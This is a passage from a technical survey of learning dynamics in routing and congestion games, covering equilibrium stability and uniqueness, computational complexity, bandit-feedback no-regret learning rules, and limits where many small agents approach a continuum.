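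rate of change of xᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ, where yᵢ minimises Fᵢ(x)·yᵢ + (w/2)·|yᵢ|².

In the running example, suppose each splitting player has 0.6 of its traffic on link A. Each player's marginal cost is then 0.6 higher on A than on B. The unregularised target puts no traffic on A, while the target with w = 1 puts 0.2 of the traffic there.

When the regularised dynamics come to rest, the players are at a regularised equilibrium. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, but no player could save more than an amount proportional to w by deviating.

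Harks considers families of delay functions that contain every positive multiple of their members, with or without an added constant. He proved that three statements about such a family are equivalent for n players:

- in every game and for every w, each regularised equilibrium is stable against small disturbances;
- in every game and for every w, the players approach the set of regularised equilibria from any start, and small disturbances cannot drive them far from it;
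- every function in the family satisfies the curvature condition.

The convergence proof tracks V, the amount by which the players could reduce their current objectives, Fᵢ(x)·yᵢ plus the penalty, by jumping to their targets. In a monotone game, V falls at a rate of at least w·|y − x|², so the players can't keep moving forever. Under the curvature condition, the unregularised dynamics also converge, to the set of Nash equilibria.

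### A three-player game that is unstable

Harks's example of instability has three players and three links, and each link has a delay of s⁶/6 plus a constant of about 0.822. Player i has 0.98 units on link i and 0.01 on each of the others. Its only choice is a number θ from −0.005 to 0.005. It takes θ off link i and adds θ to *each* of the other two, as when a detour uses two links instead of one. A negative θ does the reverse. With w = 0.03, it is a regularised equilibrium for every player to choose θ = 0.

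If all three players shift by the same θ > 0, each link loses θ from its main user and gains θ from each of the other two, so its load rises from 1 to 1 + θ. The main user, who has nearly all the traffic there, now has more reason to shift traffic away. For each unit of the common shift, the marginal cost of shifting further falls by about 0.8, so the players' shifts reinforce each other. Near the equilibrium, the common shift grows like e^(7.9t).

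The growth stops when the players reach the end of their range at θ = 0.005, and they stay there. If they start with a small common shift in the opposite direction, they stop at −0.005. The instability therefore leads them to a different equilibrium rather than to endless cycles.

If delays are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, six is the lowest possible degree for such an example with three players. Harks also constructs unstable examples on directed networks without cycles, where all delays are positive, so the unusual strategy sets are not essential.

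On parallel links, by contrast, he proved that a regularised equilibrium in which every player uses every link is stable against small disturbances, even if the delays violate the curvature condition. If the total load rises on one link, it must fall on another, so players cannot raise the load on every link as they do in the three-player game. Near the equilibrium, deviations in the total loads die out on their own because the relevant coefficients, (n + 1)·c′(s) + s·c″(s), are never negative. Deviations in which players trade places without changing the total loads also die out. The game may still fail to be monotone, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence from distant starting points.

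### One equilibrium or several

With w = 0 and the constant at about 0.793, the three-player game has at least three Nash equilibria, in which all players choose the same θ: −0.005, 0 or 0.005. At either end of the range, each player would shift further if it could.

For the same families of delay functions, Harks proved that every n-player game has exactly one equilibrium if and only if each function satisfies the curvature condition and c(s) + s·c′(s) is strictly increasing. To show that a violation leads to several equilibria, he gives an index of +1 or −1 to each equilibrium that meets a mild technical condition. The indices must add up to 1, and his construction produces an equilibrium with index −1, so there must be others.

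Bhaskar, Fleischer, Hoy and Huang built a network with several equilibria, using very steep delays that were the same for all players. They also asked which networks rule out multiple equilibria for any convex delays. According to Harks and Timmermans, for two players these are the generalised series-parallel networks, a class slightly larger than the networks built by joining smaller ones end to end or side by side. With more than two types of players, where types differ in size, origin or destination, only a narrower class of nearly parallel networks guarantees unique link loads.

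Parallel links belong to all of these classes, and they have only one equilibrium. To see why, suppose there were two, with different total loads. Some player would then have more traffic in the first equilibrium than in the second on the links whose total load is higher in the first. That player has more traffic on some such link e, and less on some link f whose total load is no higher in the first equilibrium. With strictly increasing convex delays, the player's marginal cost on e is higher in the first equilibrium than in the second, and its marginal cost on f is no higher. But the player uses e in the first equilibrium, so its marginal cost on e is no higher than on f in that equilibrium. It uses f in the second, so its marginal cost on f is no higher than on e in that one, which contradicts the other comparisons. The same argument works if only the players' own loads differ.

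The argument requires two links between which a player can shift traffic one way in one equilibrium and the opposite way in the other. Polymatroids extend this idea beyond parallel links. A player with a polymatroid strategy set splits a fixed demand over resources, with a cap on the total it can put on each group of them. The caps have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a resource to a group raises the cap by no more than adding it to any smaller group inside that group. Parallel links are a special case, as are fractional combinations of the matroid strategies described earlier, such as spanning trees.

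Harks and Timmermans proved that the equilibrium is unique for a subclass of polymatroids and left the general case open. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) settled it in November. It proves that every atomic splittable congestion game on polymatroids has exactly one equilibrium if delays are continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and convex, even when each player has its own delay functions. A swap between two resources may be infeasible in these games, so the proof uses a theorem about exchanging several resources at once.

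Harks and Timmermans also show a partial converse. If at least three players have strategy sets that do not come from matroids, one can choose which resources the players share so that the game has several equilibria. Uniqueness can follow from either the curvature of the delays or the structure of the strategy sets.

### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Klimm and Warode proved in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete if players who split their traffic have different affine delay functions for the same link. They describe a PPAD problem as a possibly exponential number of states linked into directed paths, with efficient rules for finding the state before and after any given one. The starting point of one path is known, and the task is to find the end of a path or another starting point.

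In the routing game, the path comes from scaling all demands by a factor that starts at zero. As the factor changes, the equilibrium flow moves in a straight line until some player starts or stops using a link, which leads to the next state. If players have different delay functions, the factor may have to fall before it can rise further, but if all players have the same affine delay functions, it only rises.

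Finding an equilibrium among players who can split their traffic is PPAD-complete even for two players on a planar network, whereas the PLS-completeness proofs for unsplittable players use many players and highly non-planar networks. A learning rule that always brought splitting players to a precise equilibrium in polynomial time would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

Differences between players are not always harmful, though. If two players' delays on a link have slopes a₁ and a₂, the sum that must not be negative is

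2a₁u₁² + (a₁ + a₂)u₁u₂ + 2a₂u₂².

The game is monotone if, on every link, the larger slope is at most 7 + 4√3 (about 13.9) times the smaller.

Polymatroid strategy sets also remove the difficulty. For affine delays with positive slopes and whole-number caps, the November paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact equilibrium, even if delays differ between players. The algorithm first finds an equilibrium for players who can move traffic only in large packets, then repeatedly halves the packet size. Harks proved that equilibria for successive packet sizes are close, so each halving requires only limited adjustments.

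Less is known about nonlinear delays. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions*, gave two algorithms for parallel links, one that is fast when there are few players and another that is fast when there are few links. For general networks, they proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether there is an equilibrium in which no player's cost exceeds a given amount.

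### Taking turns and replying at once

Two splitting players who take turns can converge quickly. In the running example, player 1's best reply to x₂ is (3 − 2x₂)/4, and player 2's has the same form. If player 2 starts with x₂ = 1, the players choose 0.25, 0.625, 0.4375 and 0.53125 in turn, and the gap between successive choices halves each time.

Mertzios, in *Fast Convergence of Routing Games with Splittable Flows*, proved a general version for two players on a series-parallel network. Delays must be increasing and convex, and may differ between players. From the third move on, each move reroutes at most 1 − λ times as much traffic as the previous one. λ is the smallest slope of any delay function divided by the largest second derivative of a player's own cost, so the rate requires slopes that stay above zero. With m links, the rerouted amount falls below ε after order log(m/ε) moves. Mertzios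 left open whether the result extends to more players or to general networks.

Replying simultaneously is riskier because play may not converge. Let n players of size 1 share the two links of the running example, and let each reply to the others' traffic in the previous round. A player's new deviation from the equal split is −½ times the sum of the others' previous deviations. If all start with the same deviation, its size halves each round with two players, stays the same with three, and grows by half with four. Four players end up sending all their traffic over A in one round and all of it over B in the next, with a delay of 4 instead of the equilibrium delay of 2. This happens even though the traffic is divisible, the potential is strictly convex and the equilibrium is unique. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) note a similar failure of best replies in linear Cournot competition, where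 firms choose how much to produce and the price falls linearly with total output.

The four players converge if they take smaller steps. With projected gradient descent on their marginal costs, they converge for any step size below 2/5. For n players, the upper limit on the step size is 2/(n + 1).

### Learning rules with guarantees

Even-Dar and colleagues' theory covers any no-regret rule when delays are affine. They call a game socially concave if some positively weighted sum of the players' payoffs is concave and each player's payoff is convex in the others' strategies. In terms of costs, the weighted sum must be convex and each player's cost must be concave in the others' strategies. Affine routing games meet both conditions on any network, because the total cost is convex and each player's cost is linear in the others' loads.

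The proof compares each player's cost at the average strategies with its cost if it alone switched to its best reply. By convexity, the players' total cost at the average strategies is at most their average total cost over the rounds. Since a player's cost is linear in the others' loads, its best reply to their average strategies has the same cost against that average as it would have on average if played in every round. The amounts that players could save by switching alone therefore add up to at most their total regret per round, so if that regret vanishes, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

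This argument fails when delays curve upwards, because a player's cost is then convex in the others' loads. If the curvature condition holds, the earlier argument for monotone games still shows that the average strategies approach equilibrium. But the players' regret must then vanish when calculated from marginal costs, which is a stronger requirement than vanishing regret in their actual costs.

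In the routing result of Chen and Lu (2014), *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games with Splittable Flows*, players respond to the delays of paths and ignore how their choices affect their own traffic. They therefore converge to the Wardrop equilibrium of a continuum, although the paper's title suggests a theorem about large players. In the variant where B has a constant delay of 2, two such players would send everything over A, and each would have a delay of 2. Either could then reduce its average delay to 1.75 by moving half of its traffic to B.

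The paper's more general theorem applies to any smooth convex function. If the players have the same affine delay functions and respond to marginal costs, they perform mirror descent on the convex potential for splitting players. Their play therefore converges day by day to a Nash equilibrium at the 1/T rate described earlier if the steps are small enough. Players may use different step sizes.

For curved delays, small gradient steps still work if the game is strongly monotone, meaning that (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is at least m·|x − y|² for some m > 0. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, one step of size η multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by at most

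1 − 2ηm + η²L².

This factor is below 1 whenever η < 2m/L². Harks proved that strong monotonicity for every choice of strategy sets requires the curvature condition to hold strictly at every load, including zero. The delay s + s³ meets this requirement for any number of players, but s³ fails because its slope is zero at zero load.

Sorin and Wan (2015), in *Finite composite games*, study six continuous-time learning processes, including the replicator equation and gradual movement towards a best reply. They treat a continuum of players, splitting players and unsplittable players together by using delays for the first, marginal costs for the second and expected costs for the third. In any game with a potential, each process improves the potential and can stop only at an equilibrium, except that the replicator equation can also stop where a better route is unused. Players in such a game may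 even follow different processes. For monotone games without a potential, Sorin and Wan find another quantity for each process that never rises, such as the distance to an equilibrium. For some of the processes, this quantity is guaranteed to keep falling only if monotonicity is strict.

On parallel links with affine delays, they construct a single potential for a mixture of drivers, splitting players and unsplittable players of any size. They maximise this potential and say it is concave, so its maximisers are exactly the equilibria. This is true for drivers and splitting players, but not when there are also unsplittable players. With just two unsplittable players on links A and B, the potential is the one calculated earlier with its sign reversed, and the coin-tossing equilibrium is a saddle point.

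## Learning from the costs of the routes actually used

The learning rules discussed so far use the cost of every path, including paths the agent did not take. A commuter who drives over link A knows how long A took, but has to guess how long B would have taken. Researchers distinguish three levels of information that an agent may receive after each round:

- With full feedback, it learns the cost of every link.
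- With semi-bandit feedback, it learns the cost of each link it used.
- With bandit feedback, it learns only the total cost of its path.

The names refer to slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they played. A driver whose route has five roads learns the travel time on each road under semi-bandit feedback, but only the total under bandit feedback. On two parallel links, the two types of feedback are the same because each path is a single link.

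### Estimating costs from partial observations

Importance weighting lets an agent estimate the cost of every link while observing only the costs of the links it uses. The agent divides each observed cost by the probability that it uses that link, and records zero for the links it did not use. Suppose player 2 is on A, so A would cost player 1 two units and B one, and player 1 takes A with probability ¼. Player 1's estimate for A is then 2 ÷ ¼ = 8 when it takes A and 0 when it takes B, which averages to the true cost of 2.

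| Player 1 takes | Probability | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¼ | 2 ÷ ¼ = 8 | 0 |
| B | ¾ | 0 | 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3 |
| Average | | 2 | 1 |

Each estimate is wrong, but on average the estimates equal the true costs, so an agent can use them in gradient descent if its steps are small enough for the errors to cancel over many rounds.

The errors are larger for links the agent rarely uses. If player 1 takes A with probability 0.01, its estimate of A's cost is 200 about once in a hundred rounds and zero otherwise. The average squared estimate, which is the squared cost divided by the probability, rises from 16 to 400. If the probability is zero, the estimate is zero whatever A costs.

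Agents must therefore explore by occasionally using every link, even those that look bad. Panageas and colleagues require an agent with m available links to choose each one in round t with probability at least t^(−1/5), or 1/m if that is lower. This minimum falls so slowly that after 100,000 rounds, an agent choosing between A and B must still take the worse link with probability at least a tenth.

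### Probabilities for links instead of paths

Standard bandit rules keep a separate weight for each path, which is impractical on large networks. A chain of 19 stages with two parallel links at each stage has 38 links but 2¹⁹ = 524,288 paths. If the agent keeps one probability per link, one trip over the upper link of the first stage improves its estimates for the half of the paths that use that link.

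The link probabilities must form a legal flow, so the probabilities of the links into an intermediate node must have the same sum as those of the links out of it. Before each trip, the agent converts them into probabilities for a small number of paths. Panageas and colleagues give a simple procedure:

1. Find the link with the smallest positive probability, and a path through it whose links all have positive probability.
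2. Assign that probability to the path, and subtract it from every link on the path.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.

Suppose a chain has two stages. The upper links have probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, and the lower links 0.3 and 0.4. The procedure assigns 0.3 to the path lower–upper, 0.3 to upper–upper and 0.4 to upper–lower. Each pass uses up the remaining probability of at least one link, so the procedure never assigns probability to more paths than there are links.

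With bandit feedback, the agent must also infer each link's effect from total costs. If upper–upper costs 5 on average, lower–upper 6 and lower–lower 8, then taking the lower link adds 1 in the first stage and 2 in the second. Upper–lower must therefore cost 7 on average, even if the agent has never taken it.

In the 19-stage chain, the costs of 20 paths are enough to calculate the cost of any path. One of the 20 uses only upper links, and the others use lower links in the first k stages and upper links after that, for k from 1 to 19. Successive paths differ in one stage, so the difference between their costs is the effect of changing the link used in that stage. The cost of any path is therefore a sum of the 20 costs with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1.

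A set of paths with this property is a barycentric spanner. The small coefficients keep estimation errors from growing. Suppose the agent instead tried the all-upper path and the 19 paths that differ from it in one stage. To find the cost of the all-lower path, it would add the costs of those 19 paths and subtract 18 times the cost of the all-upper path, which would multiply any error in the all-upper cost by 18. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* gives a fast way to construct spanners on networks without directed cycles, and its learning rule explores by taking the paths in the spanner.

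### How many rounds indivisible agents need

*Learning with bandit feedback in potential games* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2017) studied agents who use exponential weights and observe only their own payoffs. According to Michou and colleagues, the paper showed that in generic potential games these agents converge with probability 1 to a Nash equilibrium or an approximation of one. Later work has looked for bounds on the number of rounds that do not grow with the number of paths.

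*Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such bound for agents who learn independently. Each agent keeps its strategy fixed for a block of rounds and averages its estimates. It then shifts some probability to the path that looks best and mixes in an exploration distribution. With bandit feedback, this distribution minimises the largest variance among the path estimates, so that variance depends on the number of links instead of the number of paths.

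Cui and colleagues bound the sum of the exploitability in every round, which they call Nash regret. Over T rounds it grows at most like T^(5/6), so average exploitability falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6), and on the order of 1/ε⁶ rounds are enough to reduce it to ε. Because the bound is on the sum, it covers the average round, although they describe it as a guarantee about the best round. The guarantee holds only if all agents use the rule. They left open whether a rule could also ensure low regret for an agent whose opponents behave differently.

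Panageas and colleagues found such a rule for semi-bandit feedback. It is projected gradient descent on the link probabilities, with importance-weighted costs and the minimum probability described above. Because the cost estimates are right on average, when all agents use the rule, they together perform gradient descent on the expected potential, with random errors in the gradient.

With n agents and m links, average exploitability falls to ε within on the order of n^6.5·m⁷/ε⁵ rounds if the agents know n and m. Over T rounds, each agent's regret grows at most like T^(4/5), whatever the others do. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* extends both guarantees to bandit feedback, where the number of rounds still grows like 1/ε⁵ but with higher powers of n and m.

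With full feedback, gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Cui and colleagues show that a coordinator can achieve the same rate with partial feedback. For example, a navigation app could pool the costs that all drivers observe to estimate each link's cost at each load. It would lower its estimates for loads with little data, so that drivers try them, and recommend an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, while the 1/ε⁵ in the bound for agents learning alone is 100,000. Much of the extra time in the bounds therefore comes from having each agent learn only from its own observations.

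The bounds may be pessimistic. For two agents on two links, the factor n^6.5·m⁷ exceeds 11,000. In simulations on chain networks, Panageas and colleagues found that the exploitability of the agents' average strategies fell roughly as t^(−1/2), much faster than the t^(−1/5) in their theorem.

Other goals allow faster learning. *Convergence to Equilibrium of No-regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, by Cevher, Dadi and colleagues, uses exponential weights on links. Each agent's regret grows like √T, and play can converge almost exponentially fast if the game has a strict Nash equilibrium, in which every agent would lose by deviating. *Efficient kernelized learning in polyhedral games beyond full information*, by Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2025), addresses the computing time of learning with very many paths, but aims for the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria.

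### A penalty on disagreement

Agents can leave an equilibrium after reaching it even when a bound holds for the average round. Michou and colleagues obtain a bound for every round by choosing in advance to target the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every agent uses each link with the same probability as everyone else. They assume that all agents have the same set of strategies and that link costs strictly increase with load.

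Among profiles where all agents behave alike, the expected potential is strongly convex and this equilibrium is its only minimum. To offset the downward curvature in other directions, Michou and colleagues add a penalty,

(ρ/2) × the sum over agents of |xᵢ − average x|²,

where xᵢ is the vector of agent i's link probabilities and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty and its gradient are zero when all agents agree, so the symmetric equilibrium stays where it was.

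For the two players on links A and B, who take A with probabilities p and q, the penalty is ½ρ(p − q)². With ρ = 2, adding it to the expected potential gives

2pq − p − q + 3 + (p − q)² = p² + q² − p − q + 3.

The saddle at (½, ½) has become the only minimum, with a value of 2.5. The two pure equilibria had a potential of 2, but the penalty raises the value there to 3. For this game, any ρ above 1 makes the sum of the potential and the penalty strictly convex.

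In general, let δ and Δ be the smallest and largest increases in a link's cost when one more agent joins. The sum is strongly convex if, for every link,

ρ > δ + (n/2)(Δ − δ).

If a link's cost equals its load, both increases are 1, and any ρ above 1 is enough, however many agents there are. If the cost is the square of the load and there are ten agents, the increases range from 3 to 19, so ρ must exceed 83.

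The gradient of the penalty depends on the other agents' probabilities, which an agent cannot see. But if it observes the load on each link it uses, it can estimate them by importance weighting. Suppose player 1 takes A with probability ¼ and player 2 takes it with probability 0.6. Player 1 records 1 ÷ ¼ = 4 when it meets player 2 on A, and zero otherwise. They meet there in 15% of rounds, so the average of its records is 0.6, player 2's probability. With more agents, the same calculation gives the sum of the others' probabilities. An agent that knows the cost functions can work out the loads from the costs instead of observing them.

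Each agent then repeats four steps:

1. Mix its current link probabilities with a fixed exploration distribution, which has a weight proportional to t^(−1/3) in round t.
2. Draw a path from the mixture, and observe the costs and loads of its links.
3. Estimate the gradient of the potential plus the penalty.
4. Take a projected gradient step of a size proportional to 1/t.

The exponent −1/3 balances two sources of error. More exploration makes the estimates less noisy, but also moves agents' play further from the strategies they have learned. If the exploration weight is t^(−b), noise adds an error of order t^(−(2 − b)) to the squared distance from equilibrium in each round, and exploration adds one of order t^(−(1 + 2b)). The two orders are equal at b = 1/3.

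The expected squared distance from equilibrium then falls like t^(−2/3), and expected exploitability like t^(−1/3), from any starting strategies. The strategies also converge with probability 1. With this amount of exploration, no better rate is possible in general. For example, if route A's cost is its load and route B's cost is its load plus 3, both players should always take A, but exploration keeps sending them to B, where their cost is at least 2 higher than on A.

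The table compares these results by how the number of rounds grows as the target exploitability ε shrinks.

| Rule | What it uses | Order of rounds | Rounds covered | Low regret against any opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator (2022) | Costs that all agents observe | 1/ε² | Average | Not applicable |
| Blocks of rounds with exploration (2022) | Own link costs, or only their total | 1/ε⁶ | Average | Not proved |
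| Gradient descent with a minimum probability (2023) | Own link costs | 1/ε⁵ | Average | Yes |
| Gradient descent with a spanner (2024) | Own total cost | 1/ε⁵ | Average | Yes |
| Consensus penalty (2026) | Own link costs and loads | 1/ε³ | Every round | No |

### What the agents give up

The consensus penalty works only if everyone uses it. With ρ = 2, the slope of the penalised potential in p is 2p − 1, which does not depend on q. Player 1 therefore moves towards p = ½ even if player 2 always takes A. Player 1's average cost is then 1.5, although always taking B would cost 1. With ρ = 10, player 1 ends up taking A nine times in ten. Michou and colleagues prove that, for any ρ above 1, player 1's regret per round against an opponent who always takes A tends to 1 − 1/ρ. They suggest that agents monitor their regret and permanently drop the penalty if the regret grows too large.

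The rule also requires agents to know how many of them there are, and enough about the costs to choose ρ and the step size. They must all have the same options, which rules out most road networks, where drivers have different origins and destinations.

Even if these conditions hold, the symmetric equilibrium may be worse than a pure one. In the running example, each player's average cost is 1.5 in the symmetric equilibrium and 1 in either pure equilibrium. If 100 agents choose among 100 links, each with a cost equal to its load, a pure equilibrium puts one agent on each link at a cost of 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent shares its link with 0.99 others on average, so its average cost is 1.99. The relative difference is much smaller when many agents share each link. With 100 agents on two such links, the average cost is 50.5 in the symmetric equilibrium and 50 in a pure one.

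### Noisy travel times in a continuum

A continuum of drivers can still converge with partial feedback, because vanishing regret is enough to bring the average flow to a Wardrop equilibrium and some bandit rules have vanishing regret. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* cites one, GeometricHedge, whose regret grows like m^1.5·√T for an agent who sees only its total cost. If all drivers use it, the tangent inequality for the Beckmann potential implies that the average flow's potential gap shrinks at least as fast as m^1.5/√T. For indivisible agents, the same rule guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

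Travel times may also vary for reasons other than drivers' choices, such as weather or accidents. *Fast Routing under Uncertainty* (Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) studies a navigation app that recommends a flow each round and then observes the travel time on every link, with random disturbances, so it receives full feedback with noise. The target is a flow in which no driver could lower their expected travel time by switching paths, and such flows minimise the average Beckmann potential.

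Without noise, the app can improve on the 1/T rate of mirror descent. Accelerated methods build up momentum in directions where the potential keeps falling, and shrink the gap at a rate of 1/T². But the accelerated version of exponential weights that Vu and colleagues describe has a step size that depends on how steep the costs are, and its guarantee applies to a flow that the app never recommends. With noise, it may not converge, because random errors do not add up to a consistent direction. Ordinary exponential weights with shrinking steps still converges with noise, but the gap of the average flow shrinks only at a rate of 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

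Vu and colleagues' method, AdaWeight, converges at a rate of 1/T² without noise and 1/√T with it, and the app does not need to know whether there is noise. In each round, the app obtains travel times for a test flow and for the flow it recommends, then sets its step size according to how much the two sets of times have differed so far. The step size settles at a positive value if the differences die out, and shrinks like 1/√t if noise keeps them large. The guarantee applies to the recommended flow, which is an average of the flows computed so far, with more weight on recent ones.

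AdaWeight needs about three times as many rounds to reduce the bound on the potential gap tenfold when there is no noise, and a hundred times as many when there is noise. The bounds depend on the number of paths P only through (log P)^1.5. On the Sioux Falls network with 3,000 paths and no noise, the gap shrank at the faster, noise-free rate. On a random network with noisy travel times, AdaWeight and ordinary exponential weights converged, but the accelerated method did not.

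Unlike an app that recommends routes to everyone, individual drivers cannot pool observations from the whole network, and the 1/T² rate does not apply to them. According to Cui and colleagues, Chen and Lu also analysed bandit feedback in games with a convex potential, but their bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of links.

### Large players who see only their total cost

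A player who can split its traffic can explore more easily than an indivisible agent, which must use a whole trip for each test. The player can send a little traffic over every link in every round and observe all the delays. But the delays alone do not determine its marginal costs, which also depend on how steeply each delay rises with load.

If the player observes only its total cost, it must estimate the slope by varying its own split. Suppose player 2 has half of its traffic on A, and player 1 puts 0.6 of its traffic there in one round and 0.8 in the next. Its costs are 1.02 and 1.18, so it estimates a slope of 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8, which is the true slope at a share of 0.7. If player 2 reduces its share to 0.4 between the two rounds, player 1's second cost is 1.12 and its estimate is 0.5. The true slope at a share of 0.7 was 0.8 before player 2 moved and 0.6 afterwards, so the estimate is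 wrong for both rounds.

Learning is still possible if the game is monotone. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024), Dong, Wang and Yu gave the first bounds on how fast the last iterate converges in monotone games when each player observes only its own cost. For strongly monotone games, they proved a rate of T^(−1/4) with high probability. Routing games in which players split their traffic are monotone if the delays meet Harks's limit on curvature, and strongly monotone if they meet its strict form. If the delays exceed that limit, these theorems may not apply.

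## Treating many small indivisible agents as a continuum

A real road has a finite number of drivers, each of whom takes up some space. Results about a continuum still apply to these drivers, with a small error, if the results concern the total traffic on each link and each driver is small compared with that traffic. These results do not determine which driver uses which link, and some hold only for a limited time.

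### Equilibria of many small agents

Cominetti and colleagues consider a sequence of games with more and more unsplittable agents, where the largest agent weight w shrinks to zero and total demand approaches a fixed level. They prove that the loads in any sequence of mixed Nash equilibria approach the loads of Wardrop equilibria. The agents may differ in weight, origin and destination, so the theorem also covers games with no potential and no pure equilibrium.

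The proof has two steps. First, random variation in the loads shrinks as agents get smaller. When agents randomise independently, the variance of a link's load is at most ¼Σwᵢ², which is at most ¼w times total demand. If 10,000 equal agents make up a demand of 1, the standard deviation of each load is at most 0.005. Second, an agent that switches to a link raises that link's load by at most w, so the agent compares almost the same costs as a negligible driver would. In the limit, no path in use costs more than an alternative.

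If the slopes of the costs have a positive lower bound and change gradually with load, the root-mean-square difference between a link's load and its Wardrop load is at most θ√w. For linear costs,

θ = ½√d + √(2κd · s_max/s_min),

where d is total demand, κ is the largest number of links on a path, and s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest slopes. On two links whose costs equal their loads, with a demand of 1, θ is about 1.91. The error for 1,000 equal agents is therefore at most 0.06. If they all toss fair coins, it is actually 0.016.

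The bound grows without limit as the smallest slope approaches zero, and an example by Cominetti and colleagues shows that the error can too. Drivers from two origins can use a central road, whose delay equals its load. Each origin has its own access road to the central road and an outer road that avoids it. The delay on each access and outer road is 0.01 times its load, and there are 2,650 drivers from the first origin and 2,703 from the second. In the Wardrop equilibrium, the central road carries 26.5 units of traffic, all from the second origin. With drivers of size 1, there is a pure Nash equilibrium in which it carries 25 drivers from the first origin and one from the second. The load on the central road differs by only half a driver between the two equilibria, but the load on each access road differs by about 25. This is possible because delay on the access and outer roads rises so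 slowly with load that changing which origin's drivers use the central road barely affects anyone's travel time.

### Full-sized agents who are rarely present

Agents can also be "small" because they are seldom on the road. Suppose each of 1,000 commuters independently uses a pair of links in a given minute with probability 0.002. On average two are present, and each adds a full unit to the load the other faces. Adding more commuters and lowering the probability to keep the mean at two doesn't remove the randomness, because the number present approaches a Poisson distribution, under which nobody is there 13.5% of the time.

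Cominetti and colleagues prove that, as the largest participation probability u shrinks to zero, equilibrium loads approach Poisson random variables. The means of these variables are the loads of a Wardrop equilibrium, but with each cost function c replaced by

č(x) = E[c(1 + X)], where X is Poisson with mean x.

The 1 stands for the driver's own presence. If the cost is c(k) = k, then č(x) = 1 + x.

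The limit is a Poisson game, a model that Roger Myerson introduced in 1998. The numbers of players of each type are independent Poisson variables, and no player knows who else is present. All players of the same type use the same strategy, which may be mixed. Each player has the same beliefs about the number of other players as an outside observer has about the total number.

The two limits can lead to different equilibria. If link B has a constant delay of 2 and demand is 2, a continuum of drivers all take A. In the Poisson game with an expected demand of 2, the links are equally attractive when 1 + x = 2, so on average only one driver takes A. Cominetti and colleagues give a similar example of a network with a free shortcut, which all or nearly all agents use when weights shrink but nobody uses when participation probabilities shrink.

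According to Cominetti's slides, the error in the probability of any event about a link's load is at most a constant times √u if a second user always raises the link's delay. For the 1,000 commuters on two links with c(k) = k, the paper's more detailed formula gives a bound of u + 2√u, or about 0.09. The theorem covers polynomial costs but not costs that grow extremely fast, such as factorials.

Cominetti and colleagues support the Poisson model with counts of cars on a Dublin road in ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings over two years. The week-to-week variation in the counts was roughly that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. This variation matters most when there are few cars, because the standard deviation of a Poisson variable is the square root of its mean, which is 10% of the mean for 100 cars and 1% for 10,000.

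### Large players who become small

In 1985, Haurie and Marcotte proved the first limit theorem for players who can split their traffic. They replaced each player with n equal, smaller players and showed that the Nash equilibria approach a Wardrop equilibrium as n grows. Cominetti's slides extend this to players of unequal size. If delays strictly increase with load, the total loads in all equilibria approach the same values as the players shrink, even when large players have several equilibria.

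Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, bound the error on parallel links. Suppose each player has the same options as the part of the continuum it replaces. The squared distance between the total flows in the two equilibria is then at most

2C(M + 1)²μ / c₀,

where μ is the largest player's share of the population, C and c₀ are the largest and smallest slopes, and M is the largest demand per unit of population.

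The actual error can be much smaller than the formula's bound. Suppose route A's delay equals its load, route B's delay equals its load plus 1, and total demand is 2. In the continuum model, the load on A is 1.5. With K equal players, it is lower by 1/(2(K + 1)). For 99 players the difference is 0.005, while the formula's bound is about 0.3.

These results concern total flows. Jacquot and Wan also prove that each player's own flow converges, but only if each player has preferences that make one split best, such as a dislike of departing from a preferred schedule. Without such preferences, many different individual flows can add up to the same total.

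### Balancing the links and sorting the agents

The expected potential of unsplittable agents shows the same separation between total and individual flows. Let N agents choose between two links that each cost load/N, so that costs stay between 0 and 1 however many agents there are. By the earlier formula for affine costs, with J the all-ones matrix and I the identity matrix, the Hessian is

(2/N)(J − I).

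The curvature is 2(N − 1)/N when all agents shift equally towards the same link, and −2/N in the N − 1 directions that leave the expected total flow unchanged. For N = 2, this is the saddle of the running example, with the costs halved.

The table also shows how fast agents who use MWU with η = 0.1 and exact expected costs move near the coin-tossing equilibrium. Each round multiplies an imbalance in total flow by 1 − η(N − 1)/(2N), which shrinks it, and multiplies differences between agents by 1 + η/(2N), which makes them grow.

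| Agents | Curvature for total flow | Curvature for disagreement | Rounds to halve an imbalance | Rounds to double a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 27 | 28 |
| 10 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 15 | 139 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | −0.002 | 14 | about 13,900 |

With 1,000 agents, total flow behaves almost exactly as it would in a convex problem. Sorting, in which each agent settles on one link, takes about a thousand times as long. It also lowers the potential much less than spreading the agents across the links does. The potential falls from 500.5 when all 1,000 agents take the same link to 250.75 when each chooses by coin toss, and then only to 250.5 when 500 are certain to take each link.

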